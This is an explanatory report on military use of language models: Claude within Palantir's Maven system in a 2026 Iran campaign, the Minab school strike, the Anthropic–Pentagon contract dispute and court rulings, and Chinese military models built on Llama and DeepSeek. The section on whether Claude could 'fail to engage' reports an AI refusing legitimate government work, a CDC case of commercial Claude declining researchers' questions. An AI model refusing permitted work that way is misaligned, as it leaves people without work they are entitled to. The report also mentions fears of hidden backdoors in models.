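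Suppose a staff can prepare 400 targets a day without a language model and 2,000 with one. It begins the war with 3,000 targets on its list, and its aircraft and ships can strike 1,000 a day. It would strike 1,000 targets on the first day in either case, even though the model makes target preparation five times faster. The daily count would differ only after five days, when the staff without the model would have used up its list and could supply just 400 new targets a day.

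CSIS describes the first day's total as ten times what was possible before MSS, but doesn't say which earlier campaign it is using for comparison. Even if the comparison is right, it applies to MSS as a whole, including the image classifiers, the combined data feeds and the program that ranks aircraft for a strike, which all predate Claude's addition to the system.

Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief, also credited the platform as a whole, saying that Epic Fury had "leveraged" MSS to strike 13,000 targets in 38 days (Breaking Defense, 2026). The Pentagon's figure of 20 billion tokens a day is better evidence of heavy language-model use, but most of that text probably had little to do with choosing targets. At an average of 342 targets a day, the total would come to about 58 million tokens, or some 80,000 pages, per target.

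### What is known about Claude's part

Officials have described Claude's role on the record only in general terms, if at all. Cooper said his command was using "a variety of advanced AI tools" to sift data, and Stanley named MSS. CSIS notes that Palantir's chief executive, Alex Karp, told reporters in March that his company's products "are integrated with Anthropic". His statement confirms that Palantir used Claude, but not that Claude contributed to any particular strike.

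Anthropic has not publicly said whether or how its tools were used in the campaign. In a lawsuit against the government on 9 March, its lawyers wrote that the Pentagon had "reportedly" attacked Iran with the help of the company's tools, citing press reports. The wording may reflect legal caution. Anthropic may also not know the details, if Manson is right that no company can fully see how its tools are used on a classified network. Anthropic and Palantir declined to comment to The Washington Post.

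Anonymous sources went further. The News International's *Anthropic’s AI tool Claude central to US campaign in Iran* (2026), which summarizes an earlier Washington Post report, cites three people who said that MSS was helping with real-time targeting and ranking targets by priority. Two of them said that most of the military had come to use Claude, paired with Maven, daily over the previous year. In its later article, the Post cited two people who said that the pairing had sped up the campaign and turned weeks of battle planning into real-time work.

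These accounts are fairly good evidence that officers used Claude during the war. Responsible Statecraft reports that Bloomberg's sources also said this and called Claude central to MSS. The accounts are much weaker evidence of what Claude did, because the most striking details describe the platform rather than Claude itself. The Post reported that Maven suggested targets, gave their coordinates and ranked them. The Decoder relays a Guardian report that Palantir's system also recommended weapons, taking into account stocks and past results, and used "automated reasoning" to assess whether a strike was legal. A specialized ranking program could make such recommendations. The "automated reasoning" might involve a language model, a set of fixed rules or both.

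The remaining claims are inferences. The Soufan Center's *AI Integration in Operation Epic Fury and Cascading Effects* (2026) states that Central Command used Claude for planning, targeting support and battlefield simulations, but calls it only "likely" that it did so through Palantir's platforms. Al-Monitor wrote that one could assume a central role for Maven given the steady pace of the strikes, but as the table shows, the pace alone can't establish that.

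Defense One's *What the Claude AI chatbot really does for CENTCOM* (2026) infers that Claude was an add-on MSS could do without. It gives two reasons: the parts of MSS that combine data and assess damage are older than any language model in it, and Palantir's AIP offered other models before Claude reached the classified networks. It also cites Shashank Joshi of The Economist, who says Claude helped coordinate the other modules but did not recommend targets directly.

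The first reason shows that MSS can run without Claude, but not how officers used Claude in March 2026. If an officer asks Claude which launchers to strike first and the answer draws on the ranking program, the officer might reasonably say that Claude recommended the targets, while an engineer might say that the ranking program did. This difference may explain some of the disagreement over whether Claude was "central" or an "add-on".

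### Human approval at several hundred targets a day

In a post on X on 11 March, Cooper answered worries about AI. "Humans will always make final decisions on what to shoot," he wrote, in a passage quoted by CSET, a research center at Georgetown University. He added that with AI, work that used to take hours or days could take seconds.

The usual procedure supports the first claim. A commander, generally one with three stars, has to approve each target, according to the former senior defense official who spoke to the Post. Critics mostly accept that a person approved the strikes, but question how much that person could check.

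A single commander approving every target around the clock would have less than three minutes for each at 500 targets a day, and less than five at 300. This gives an idea of how much the final approval depends on the earlier work being right. It isn't an estimate of the actual time, because several people can approve targets in parallel and staffs had reviewed many of the files before the war.

Defense One argues that MSS moves targets from first suggestion to selection faster than people can validate the steps between. Its main evidence is a single strike, on the school in Minab, which shows that validation failed there but not how often it failed elsewhere. Three people familiar with the vetting process told the Post that older targets may not have received updated vetting because of the campaign's speed and scale. Retired Lieutenant General Jack Shanahan, who led the Pentagon's early AI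 work from 2017, said checks had to keep up as the pressure to find more targets increased.

A commander who approves a target from a file can judge whether the weapon is suitable, the legal advice is sound and the target is worth striking. But if the file describes a school as a naval facility, the commander makes all of those judgments based on that error. Even if Cooper's statement is true, what it describes may therefore give little protection against bad data.

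### The school in Minab

On the first morning of the war, two Tomahawk missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school for girls and its grounds in Minab, in southern Iran. Bloomberg's investigation, published by the Los Angeles Times as *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026), reported more than 150 people killed, including at least 123 children. Iranian state media reported at least 175 deaths. Fox News' *Hegseth announces Pentagon probe into deadly strike on Iranian school* reported that the US government had not confirmed any toll when the Pentagon announced a formal investigation in March, led by a general from outside Central Command.

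President Trump at first suggested that Iran might have fired the missiles. The Post noted that Iran has no Tomahawks, and a preliminary Pentagon inquiry found that the United States was probably responsible. The Pentagon has not released the full report. In October 2026, sources told Bloomberg that Pentagon officials planned to hold it until after the November midterm elections at the earliest (*Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*, carried by The Straits Times). CNN reported that the military had delayed an intelligence review of the strike, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*. Most of what outsiders know about the cause therefore comes from officials who described the investigation anonymously.

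#### Old data

The best-supported cause of the school bombing is an out-of-date record. The building had once belonged to a naval base of the Revolutionary Guard, Iran's most powerful military force. Satellite images examined by the Post show that a wall separated the school from the base by 2015 and that the school had its own entrances by early 2016. An image from 2018 shows brightly painted walls and a soccer pitch. Reuters also found in a visual investigation that the school had a website and had been online for years (*Bombed Iranian girls' school had vivid website and yearslong online presence*, published in The Business Standard).

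The target record still classified the site as a Revolutionary Guard facility. Two sources told Reuters (2026) in March that outdated targeting data might explain the strike, and officials who later spoke to Bloomberg agreed. At least one American analyst had noticed changes at the site as early as 2019. The analyst logged them in a system that was not connected to the main military intelligence database, so the correction never reached the people choosing targets.

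A person familiar with the process told the Post that either the DIA or Central Command's own intelligence staff was probably responsible for updating the record. In early accounts, one source said the building was on the list as a factory, while another mentioned a nearby arms depot and did not know whether the Americans had confused the two.

#### Human review

The old record alone should not have led to the strike, because several people had a chance to catch it. Officials told Bloomberg that the order for an overwhelming first attack had left less time to finalize targets. The order also came after Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had dismantled most of the units that worked to prevent civilian harm. Central Command's team had shrunk from ten people to one, and nobody from any such team reviewed the Minab site. These reviews were not mandatory, but they had become routine.

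A review would have included a map of the civilians around the target, and someone making that map in 2026 would have had a good chance of noticing a school that had been open for years. The officials did not claim that a review would certainly have saved the school.

A United Nations fact-finding mission found that the United States had not done everything feasible to verify the target and that this "went beyond negligence", according to the Los Angeles Times. Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery* reports that the mission saw reasonable grounds to believe that both this strike and another, which killed 22 people in the town of Lamerd, were war crimes. The mission's report is not binding, and the Pentagon declined to comment on it.

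#### The software

Staff loaded the Minab site into MSS with other possible targets, and the site emerged as one of the recommended targets for the first day. People involved in the investigation said MSS had cut work on target lists from hours to several minutes. The officials also said some Central Command staff had relied too much on the platform's AI and had expected it to flag old or inconsistent intelligence. They could not explain why the staff had expected this.

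Palantir replied that it is not responsible for the underlying data or for finding deficiencies in it, and that there is no evidence its software was at fault. Both sides have a stake in the dispute, since Pentagon officials would bear less of the blame if the software was partly responsible, and Palantir wants to keep a contract worth more than a billion dollars. But their accounts are compatible, because MSS could have worked exactly as Palantir built it while officers relied on a check it did not perform.

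After the strike, Palantir added a feature to MSS that re-examines the intelligence behind a target and flags inaccuracies that people may have missed, according to a person familiar with the work who spoke to Bloomberg. The person said it had already caught some, but did not say what kind of program does this. Some of the work does not need a language model. For example, a simple rule could flag every target whose record nobody has compared with a new image for a year.

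#### Whether a language model was involved

No public evidence ties Claude or any other language model to the choice of the school. Bloomberg's sources blamed over-reliance on MSS's "artificial intelligence", a term that also covers the system's classifiers and ranking programs. heise online's *Alleged US attack on school in Iran* concluded that, contrary to many early reports, a chatbot such as Claude had apparently played no decisive role. The former defense official who spoke to the Post cautioned against blaming either Maven or generative AI, and said it would be surprising if the site had not already been on a target list.

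The claim closest to a link appeared in Week in Worcester, a local outlet. Defense One reports that the outlet quoted a Pentagon logistics programmer as saying that the department had built "a Claude-based system" into many core operational decisions. The programmer was describing the department's general practice, so the quotation does not establish what happened to the Minab record.

A language model almost certainly did not invent the site's classification, which apparently dates from when the building still belonged to the base, some ten years before the war and long before MSS had a language model. A model could still have passed the classification on, for example in a summary of naval targets. Air Force Times reports that on 12 March more than 120 House Democrats asked the Pentagon whether it had used AI, including MSS, to identify the school as a target. An answer about AI in general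 would not show whether a language model was involved.

Minab is therefore weak evidence about whether language models make targeting more dangerous. A system made only of specialized programs could have failed in the same way, since a ranking program that receives a site labeled "Revolutionary Guard facility" will rank it as one. A language model might have helped, because it can search free-text remarks like the ones the analyst logged in 2019, but only if somebody had first connected the two databases and then queried the model.

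### The capture of Nicolás Maduro

The Pentagon had reportedly used Claude two months before the Iran war, in the operation in which American forces captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, in Caracas on 3 January 2026. The press reported Claude's role in February, which may be why CSIS dates the capture to that month.

According to Defense One, the reports indicated that Pentagon leaders had planned the mission with Anthropic's tools, including Claude. CSIS adds only that Claude ran through an unspecified Palantir system. Neither account gives enough detail to tell whether this meant summarizing reports about Caracas, drafting the raid plan, or something in between. The evidence is weaker than for Iran, where sources for several newsrooms at least agreed that Claude was part of MSS.

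### Records that would settle the question

The most useful records would be the logs of the language tools in MSS. A full log would contain each question an officer asked, the data the software supplied to the model, the model's answer, any change the model made to a target's record and whether a person confirmed that change. Every target in the DIA's database has its own "basic encyclopedia" number, so investigators could search the logs for the Minab site's number. If the logs were complete and did not contain the site's number, name or coordinates before the strike, their absence would be strong evidence that no language model had handled the file.

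Analysts could use logs to establish that the model took part, but not whether it made the targeting better or worse. To judge its effect, analysts with no role in the campaign would have to check a random sample of the 13,000 targets to find out what each site was on the day of the strike. They could then compare the error rate in files the model had worked on with the rate in the rest. The sample would need to be large, because if one target in a hundred was wrong, a sample of 500 would contain only about five errors, too few to compare the two groups. Officers may also have used the model more on difficult targets, which would make it look worse than it was.

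To compare Epic Fury with an earlier campaign, the Pentagon would have to count targets the same way for both and allow for differences in aircraft, munitions and preparation. Any gain over a much older war would also reflect everything else that changed in between, from the shared map to the image classifiers. Central Command's strikes in 2024, before Palantir announced that it would bring Claude to classified networks, would make a better baseline because the command was already using MSS. The comparison would also need the staff hours spent on each target and the number of wrong targets, but the Pentagon has published neither for Iran.

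## The Anthropic dispute and the replacement of Claude

### The 2025 contracts

In the summer of 2025 the Pentagon signed contracts worth up to $200 million each with four frontier model developers: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI. Anthropic's two-year contract covered the use of AI across the department. The details come from the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), in which Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled on one of Anthropic's two lawsuits against the Pentagon.

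Anthropic had a head start on the other three. Claude was already running on classified networks through Palantir, and the company had received a top secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting. The Pentagon had been using Claude Gov, a group of models Anthropic made for national security customers, since March 2025.

Refusals and usage restrictions could both limit what officers did with Claude. In a refusal, the model declines a request because of how Anthropic trained it. A usage restriction is a contract term that forbids certain uses. It binds the customer but doesn't change the model, so an officer who ignores it may still get a good answer.

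Anthropic's terms for the Pentagon were looser than its commercial ones. They let officials use Claude to analyze foreign intelligence and for offensive cyber operations, but always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. Anthropic had no technical means to enforce these terms and could not see what the Pentagon asked Claude. A monitoring program gave each prompt a risk score but could not block anything, and Anthropic had no access to the scores.

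The dispute began in the fall of 2025, when Anthropic and the Pentagon discussed adding Claude to GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's separate portal for using commercial models in unclassified work. The Pentagon told Anthropic that it would first have to drop all its restrictions and allow Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of them but kept the two on surveillance and autonomous warfare.

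### The two exceptions

A fully autonomous weapon chooses and attacks targets without a person's approval. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told the Pentagon in emails that Claude could not yet do this reliably, and that a mistake could have grave consequences. He wrote that his proposals came from Anthropic's understanding of how its models behave and fail, and that he was not second-guessing the military's expertise. Anthropic could in principle withdraw its objection about reliability once a later model had passed suitable tests.

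The objection to mass surveillance is more lasting. Anthropic argued that AI makes new kinds of surveillance possible and that existing law does not address them. It also warned that Claude might collect more information about Americans than the user intended. For example, an analyst might ask an agent whom a foreign suspect has met. The agent might then search phone location data the government bought from a broker and return profiles of 40 Americans who happened to visit the same café. The analyst wanted one or two names, and possibly nobody has broken a law. A more capable model would make this problem worse if it could find more people and write longer profiles.

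The Pentagon's main objection was that Anthropic wanted, in Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth's words, "veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military". Emil Michael, the undersecretary for research and engineering, also said that Anthropic's leaders told the Pentagon at a meeting on 4 December 2025 that it would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to one of the restrictions. This is a reasonable worry, because an officer can't wait for a company to answer while a missile is in the air. However, Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had asked for any other role in military decisions, and officers would have needed to call only about the two prohibited uses.

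The two sides therefore disagreed only about legal uses that Anthropic prohibited. Michael has since described the restrictions much more broadly. On 20 November 2026 he told CNBC that Anthropic's terms ruled out battlefield management and weapons development, according to Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). But RedState's *DC Circuit Backs Pentagon in AI Showdown With Anthropic* (2026) lists weapons development among the uses that Anthropic had permitted. Michael may have meant the stricter commercial terms, which would matter to a contractor that bought Claude in the ordinary way.

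### From ultimatum to ban

On 9 January 2026 Hegseth instructed his department to put an "any lawful use" provision into every contract for AI services. He met Amodei on 24 February. An Anthropic executive who was present said Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns "understandable", an account the government did not dispute. Hegseth then gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses.

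He said that if Anthropic refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, which would shut it out of defense work. He also said he might instead invoke the Defense Production Act to make the company supply Claude without the restrictions. The threats are hard to reconcile, because one implies that Claude is a danger to the armed forces and the other that it is essential to them.

Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. The next afternoon President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, with a six-month phase-out for the Pentagon and others. A little over an hour later Hegseth announced the supply chain designation and declared that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. The bombing of Iran began the following day, while Claude was still part of MSS.

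Hegseth signed the formal determination on 3 March, and Anthropic received it on 4 March. That morning, Michael emailed Amodei about their latest draft contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here," but no agreement followed. On 5 March the Pentagon's chief information officer gave the department 180 days, until about 1 September, to remove Anthropic's products from all its systems.

Michael had set out the case against Anthropic in a four-page memo dated 2 March. He wrote that the company could disable Claude or change its behavior during a military operation, that the model might get worse as Anthropic added data, and that it might contain hidden biases or backdoors. He also complained about Anthropic's hostility in the press.

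His last complaint was that Anthropic's leadership had questioned the use of Claude in a military operation. RedState reports that Anthropic submitted press reports to the court identifying the operation as the capture of Nicolás Maduro. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, an unnamed Anthropic executive made a comment to a software vendor. The record does not establish whether the executive doubted that the operation was legal, that it was moral, or that Claude could do what was required. Before the ban, Amodei told the Pentagon that Anthropic did not object to the use of its tools in that operation.

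### Two laws and two courts

Hegseth designated Anthropic under two laws at once. According to Mondaq's *Two Courts, Two Postures*, this led to two lawsuits because challenges under the two laws go to different courts. The first law covers only the Pentagon's procurement, and companies can challenge a designation under it in an ordinary federal trial court. The second, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act (FASCSA), applies across the government, and Congress required companies to bring challenges under it directly in the D.C. Circuit, the appeals court in Washington.

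| | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | FASCSA, 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Who can pose the risk | "an adversary" | "any person" |
| What that person might do | sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted functions, "or otherwise subvert" a system | sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted functions, extract data, "or otherwise manipulate" a product |
| Court | Federal trial court in California | D.C. Circuit |
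| Ruling | 27 August 2026, for Anthropic | 25 September 2026, for the Pentagon, 2-1 |

In California, Lin had already blocked the government's measures with a preliminary injunction in March. In August she ruled for Anthropic on nearly all its claims. She held that § 3252 targets covert acts such as planting malicious code, and that a supplier does not become an adversary by publicly insisting on contract terms. The law also requires the defense secretary to determine that no less intrusive measure would do, and Lin found that Hegseth had merely asserted this. The government conceded that he had no legal basis for barring contractors from doing any business with Anthropic.

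Her order contains the most detailed public account of how the Pentagon receives a new Claude model. Anthropic delivers the model to the Pentagon or a main contractor. Cloud companies and the Pentagon then test it with prompts that imitate real tasks, comparing its answers with people's answers and with the model's baseline results. Anthropic neither runs nor supervises these tests. Once the model is in use, Anthropic cannot access it, change it or switch it off, and the model does not change by itself. Anthropic could alter its behavior only by training a replacement, which the Pentagon would have to decide to install.

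This account comes from a declaration by Anthropic's head of public sector, so the company had an interest in it. But the government offered no evidence against it and dropped its claim that Anthropic could access a deployed model. It also conceded that Claude is no riskier than any other "black box" model. Its remaining argument was that the Pentagon could not trust Anthropic, but Lin did not think the company's criticism of government policy justified distrust.

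The D.C. Circuit had been less receptive from the start, declining in its *Order* (2026) of 8 April to suspend the designation while the case continued. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the judges weighed the "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against the prospect of courts managing how the Pentagon obtains AI during a war.

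In September Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, upheld the designation. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* explains that the case depended on the meaning of "manipulate". Katsas read the word as neutral, so that a company manipulates a product by shaping how it works. On this reading, Anthropic manipulates Claude by openly training it to refuse certain tasks. Associated Press' *Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic a Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports that the judges had no reason to doubt the company's "noble intentions", but held that the law depends "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it".

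The wording of the two laws accounts for much of the difference between the rulings. The appeals judges accepted that § 3252 requires a bad motive and that Lin could reasonably find none. They differed with her on other points that have nothing to do with the word "manipulate":

- Lin found that the government had punished Anthropic for its speech, which violates the First Amendment. She pointed to the language of the February posts and to the fact that Michael kept negotiating after the designation. Katsas found that the Pentagon had acted because Anthropic refused a contract term. He noted that the department had never retaliated during years of public advocacy by the company.
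- Lin held that the government should have let Anthropic respond before the ban, because nothing was urgent enough to justify skipping that step. The appeals court accepted that the Pentagon had to move fast and held that a chance to respond afterwards was enough.
- The appeals court allowed the Pentagon to make a "clean break" with Anthropic instead of reviewing Claude's uses system by system. It also doubted that the designation had done the company much harm, since its reported valuation had risen to more than $900 billion in the meantime.

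Neither ruling requires the Pentagon to use Claude. Lin wrote that the department is free to choose its AI suppliers, and Amodei had repeatedly offered to help it switch to another supplier. The appeals ruling also lets the Pentagon forbid its contractors to use Claude in their work for the department. Other federal agencies may still use Claude.

### Could Claude fail to engage?

Amodei had argued that Claude was too unreliable for autonomous weapons. The Pentagon argued that Anthropic's restrictions made it unreliable for all other uses, because officers might come to depend on it and then have a request refused at a critical moment. The appeals court found this fear reasonable. MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation* quotes Katsas as writing that a "critical defense system" might "fail to engage" as expected. The Pentagon warned that people could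 die as a result, according to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026).

The evidence that Claude had refused government users came from one agency, evidently the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), where Claude had declined to answer researchers' questions. The CDC was using the ordinary commercial Claude, which has more safeguards than Claude Gov. The record does not include the questions, but a model trained not to help people make biological weapons might turn down a legitimate question about a dangerous virus. Anthropic worked with its partners and the government to fix the problem, and Lin found no sign that the CDC was dissatisfied with the result.

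The CDC case is good evidence that a commercial model can refuse legitimate government work, and that both the developer and the customer may fail to foresee the refusal. It is much weaker evidence about Claude in MSS. Nobody cited a case of Claude Gov refusing a military request. Anthropic's head of public sector said that, apart from the negotiations over restrictions, government customers had given only positive feedback about Claude's performance.

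The judges also relied on the dispute over the overseas operation, which they believed left the Pentagon unsure what the contract allowed and therefore what Claude would do. But uncertainty about the contract does not imply uncertainty about Claude's behavior. Even if an Anthropic executive had objected to the Maduro operation, the copy of Claude on the classified network would have given the same answers as it had the day before.

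Katsas wrote that Anthropic was "willing and able to enforce contractual restrictions through model training" and so might build its two exceptions into a later version of Claude. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) notes that the court thought it was enough that Anthropic had trained the model and could in theory supply updates. This argument holds despite the government's concession about deployed models, because Anthropic would make the change before the Pentagon received the new version.

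The obvious safeguard is the testing done before a new model goes into use. Lin considered it important that the government had not shown why this testing would be inadequate. Testing would probably catch a model that refused every question about missile launchers, but it could easily miss a rare refusal. If a model refuses one legitimate military request in 10,000, a test with 1,000 prompts has a 90 percent chance of finding no refusals. Testers would need about 30,000 prompts for a 95 percent chance of seeing at least one. Officers making 50,000 requests a day would get about five refusals.

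At the hearing in May, Katsas worried that the model was "still unpredictable", and Rao called it "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. The same is true of the models that have replaced Claude. Their developers also train them to refuse some requests, and the Pentagon can't determine what any language model will refuse by inspecting its parameters. But Anthropic had openly said which military uses it wanted to prevent, which gave it a motive to train Claude to refuse them. A company that has accepted all lawful uses has less reason to train its models that way. This difference only concerns deliberate refusals. The CDC's problem was apparently an accident, and a contract that allows all lawful uses would not have prevented it.

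The harm from a refusal also depends on the task. If Claude declines to summarize a report about a missile launcher, the analyst can read the report or ask another model, but a counter-drone crew that relies on a model to pass on an order may have only a few seconds to find another way. The court did not need to distinguish such cases because, as Steptoe explains, it asked only whether Hegseth's judgment was reasonable and deferred to the government on national security. The ruling therefore doesn't establish that Claude was unreliable.

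### The dissent and the request for rehearing

Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that "or otherwise manipulate" ends a list of hostile acts, including sabotage, and should cover only acts of the same kind. On the majority's reading, she wrote, a contractor must agree "to the Secretary's demands or risk being designated a national security threat". She did not believe Congress had intended this for an American company that openly builds safety restrictions into its product.

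Her concern extends well beyond AI. National Law Review gives the example of a company that rents out software online and can cut off customers who don't pay. Under the majority's reading, the government could call this ability a supply chain risk. The same would apply to any developer that can send out updates, which includes most of the software industry.

On 13 October Anthropic asked the D.C. Circuit for a rehearing, by either the same three judges or the full court. It argued that the majority had turned a law against hostile foreign actors into one that presumptively covers every government contractor, according to The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*. Anthropic also objected to the majority's view that the Pentagon's procedural failings were harmless. In *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*, Varona (2026) reports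 the company's warning that the government could punish American firms for refusing the Pentagon's demands. In *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, Frazier (2026) criticizes the majority for relying on a dictionary when Congress's own words described the threats it had in mind.

Former defense officials have supported Anthropic since the start of the case. In March, former service secretaries and retired senior officers filed a brief on its side. On 20 October, Leon Panetta, a former director of the CIA, and other former national security officials urged the full court to hear the case, arguing that Anthropic's position strengthens the American lead in AI (Foretek, 2026, *Catholic Scholars, Ex-Nat'l Security Officials Back Anthropic*). Their support suggests that not everyone with defense experience sees the restrictions as a threat. But the argument about America's lead doesn't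 address the concern about reliability, because a company can help American competitiveness and still supply a model that refuses a request at the wrong moment.

A think tank allied with Trump backed the Pentagon, citing Anthropic's own statements about the dangers of frontier models as a reason to let the ruling stand (Foretek, 2026, *'America First' Think Tank Backs Pentagon In Anthropic Fight*). The government told the court on 18 November that the case raises no legal question of broad importance (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*).

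Two days later the full court had not announced whether it would rehear the case. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks it probably will, because the court has reversed rulings in favor of the executive in three major cases since 2018. Three cases in eight years are weak evidence for a forecast, but the other judges could use the argument in Henderson's dissent.

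### ChatGPT and Grok in Maven

While the courts deliberated, the Pentagon was replacing Claude. Hegseth had told Amodei in February that he had many other vendors to choose from. He had contracts with them, but none of their models was in MSS yet. Michael later said the dependence on Claude was a mistake regardless of the dispute, because troops would have been left with inferior software if the department had relied on a model that fell behind its competitors. This is a good argument for having several suppliers.

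OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon on 27 February, within hours of the ban. In a leaked internal memo, Amodei dismissed the deal's safety measures as "safety theater". The Pentagon made agreements with other AI companies in May. Hegseth had instructed in January that all such contracts include the "any lawful use" provision.

On 10 September Michael told reporters that the move away from Anthropic on classified systems was about 90 percent complete and would finish by the end of the month. He said MSS and the other Palantir work had moved "months ago" (Vincent 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). By his account, the department had narrowly missed its deadline of about 1 September.

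Michael named two of the models that Maven's users now had. He said they liked the newer versions of OpenAI's ChatGPT "a lot better than Anthropic" and found xAI's Grok "way faster than both of them". He was defending the change in public and in court, so his remarks are much better evidence that both models were available in MSS than that either was an improvement. A fast answer is no use to an analyst if it misses a missile launcher, and people often prefer a chatbot for its style.

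The BBC's sources contradicted Michael about the timing, saying that Claude was still in MSS around the start of October, months after he said it had gone. Both accounts could be partly true. Palantir may have made the new models the standard choice while some commands kept Claude for functions they had already built with it, or one classified network may have switched before another. Michael spoke on the record and was in a position to know, but he had reason to present the change as finished. The BBC's sources had no obvious need to defend the schedule, but outsiders can't judge how much of MSS those sources could see. A list of the models available on each network, with the date of each change, would settle the matter.

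In November CNBC asked Michael whether the Pentagon was using Claude at all. He said, "Not for sort of war activities," and also excluded the supply chain and the tasks that Anthropic refuses to do, but he did not rule out every use. He had earlier treated Mythos, an Anthropic model good at finding security holes in software, as a separate, government-wide matter. Lin's order cites press reports that the National Security Agency, part of the Pentagon, had begun deploying Mythos in the spring.

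It is also unclear how far the ban extends to contractors. In October, Steptoe noted that the department still had not posted a formal exclusion order in the federal contractor database, which it must do to apply the ban broadly. National Law Review asks whether a contractor may keep an accounting program that uses Claude if the contractor's defense work depends on it only indirectly. It suggests that some contractors may find it simpler to drop Anthropic's products altogether.

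Michael gave the reporters no test results for the new models. The testing Lin described was of Claude, though the department presumably tests other companies' models in a similar way before approving them. Approving a model for a network does not test the tools that people have built with it, so a command that had tested its bridge-report function with Claude would have to repeat the test with ChatGPT or Grok. Michael did not say whether any command had done this, how many functions had changed models, or whether any functions had stopped working.

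GenAI.mil, where the dispute began, added ChatGPT and Grok around the end of August. Because the portal is for unclassified work, its users can discuss their experience more freely, but that experience is poor evidence of how the models perform in MSS. One official told Vincent that staff must run work through AI at least once before bringing it into the official's office.

Another official complained of being unable to build agents or use the models inside an email inbox. Access apparently varies, since in July members of the GenAI.mil task force were teaching sailors in Hawaii to build agents. The official pays for Claude at home and estimated that 20 minutes with it produced as much as four hours on government systems.

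## Open-weight models in the Chinese and American militaries

Anthropic could not switch off Claude on the Pentagon's classified networks, but the Pentagon still depended on the company for new versions. The developer of an open-weight model gives up even that leverage by publishing the model's parameters, the billions of numbers that training produced. Anyone can then alter the model and run it on their own computers.

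Llama 2 13B, which the American company Meta released in 2023, has 13 billion parameters. At two bytes each, they take up 26 gigabytes and fit on a memory stick. An army can use the stick to copy the model onto computers with no internet connection, where Meta cannot detect its use.

### ChatBIT

In a June 2024 paper, six Chinese researchers described ChatBIT, a military chatbot they had built on Llama 2 13B. Two of their institutions belonged to the Academy of Military Science, the leading research body of China's People's Liberation Army (PLA). Pomfret and Pang (2024) reported on the paper for Reuters that November.

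The researchers fine-tuned the model, or trained it further, on 100,000 records of military dialogue, according to The Decoder. Haver (2025) writes in *Artificial Eyes*, a study of generative AI in Chinese military intelligence, that the model specialized in open-source intelligence, which analysts gather from news, social media and other public material. The researchers thought it could also help with strategic planning, training simulations and command decisions. But they warned that existing language models hallucinated too seriously for direct use in open-source intelligence.

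ChatBIT outperformed some models that were nearly 90 percent as capable as OpenAI's GPT-4, according to EM360Tech's *Chinese researchers used Meta Llama to develop AI model for military use* (2024). The 90 percent figure describes the rival models, not ChatBIT, and may come from a different test. ChatBIT's developers made the claim themselves. Their paper is good evidence that they built a chatbot, but not that any military unit used it.

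Meta's license forbade military use, and the company said the PLA had no authorization to use Llama. Meta could do little more, because it could not take back model weights the researchers already had.

CSIS's *Defense Priorities in the Open-Source AI Debate* notes that some analysts have proposed export controls or licensing rules for open-weight models, partly out of concern that published parameters help adversaries. RSIS's *ChatBIT and the Militarisation of Open-Source AI* (2025), a commentary from Singapore, argues that international discussions of AI rules have largely neglected military use of these models. Limits on American releases would probably do little to slow the PLA now, because Chinese companies publish strong models of their own.

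### DeepSeek in notices, patents and vehicles

The Chinese company DeepSeek published the parameters of its R1 model in January 2025, and its models soon appeared in Chinese military papers and procurement notices. Papers and patents describe ideas, and procurement notices describe what a unit wants to buy. A company must still win the contract and deliver a working system before the unit can use it.

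The patents and papers contain the most ambitious plans. In December 2024 a Chinese state-owned defense institute applied for a patent on training a military language model with intercepted signals, geospatial data, reports from informants and public sources. Haver reports that the model was meant to support every phase of intelligence work. *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems* (Cheung and Lau, 2025) describes PLA researchers who recommend DeepSeek for drones, unmanned boats and electronic warfare.

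Other PLA researchers had doubts. Some considered R1 too large for small unmanned vehicles. They regarded V3, another DeepSeek model, as more compact, but found that it reasoned less deeply and sometimes assigned targets too aggressively. DeepSeek published R1 and V3 at the same size, so the researchers may have meant smaller derivatives. Evaluators also complained of small test samples and results that were hard to reproduce when the network was under stress. These complaints are probably more credible than the praise, because researchers at a military institute gain little by criticizing a national success.

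In the six months to October 2025, Cheung and Lau found dozens of procurement documents for tools based on DeepSeek. The PLA's procurement platform posts around 25,000 notices a day, so fewer than one in 10,000 named the company. Private firms won most of the contracts. A separate Reuters review, which Taipei Times (2025) carried, found a dozen tenders that named DeepSeek and one that named Qwen, Alibaba's family of models.

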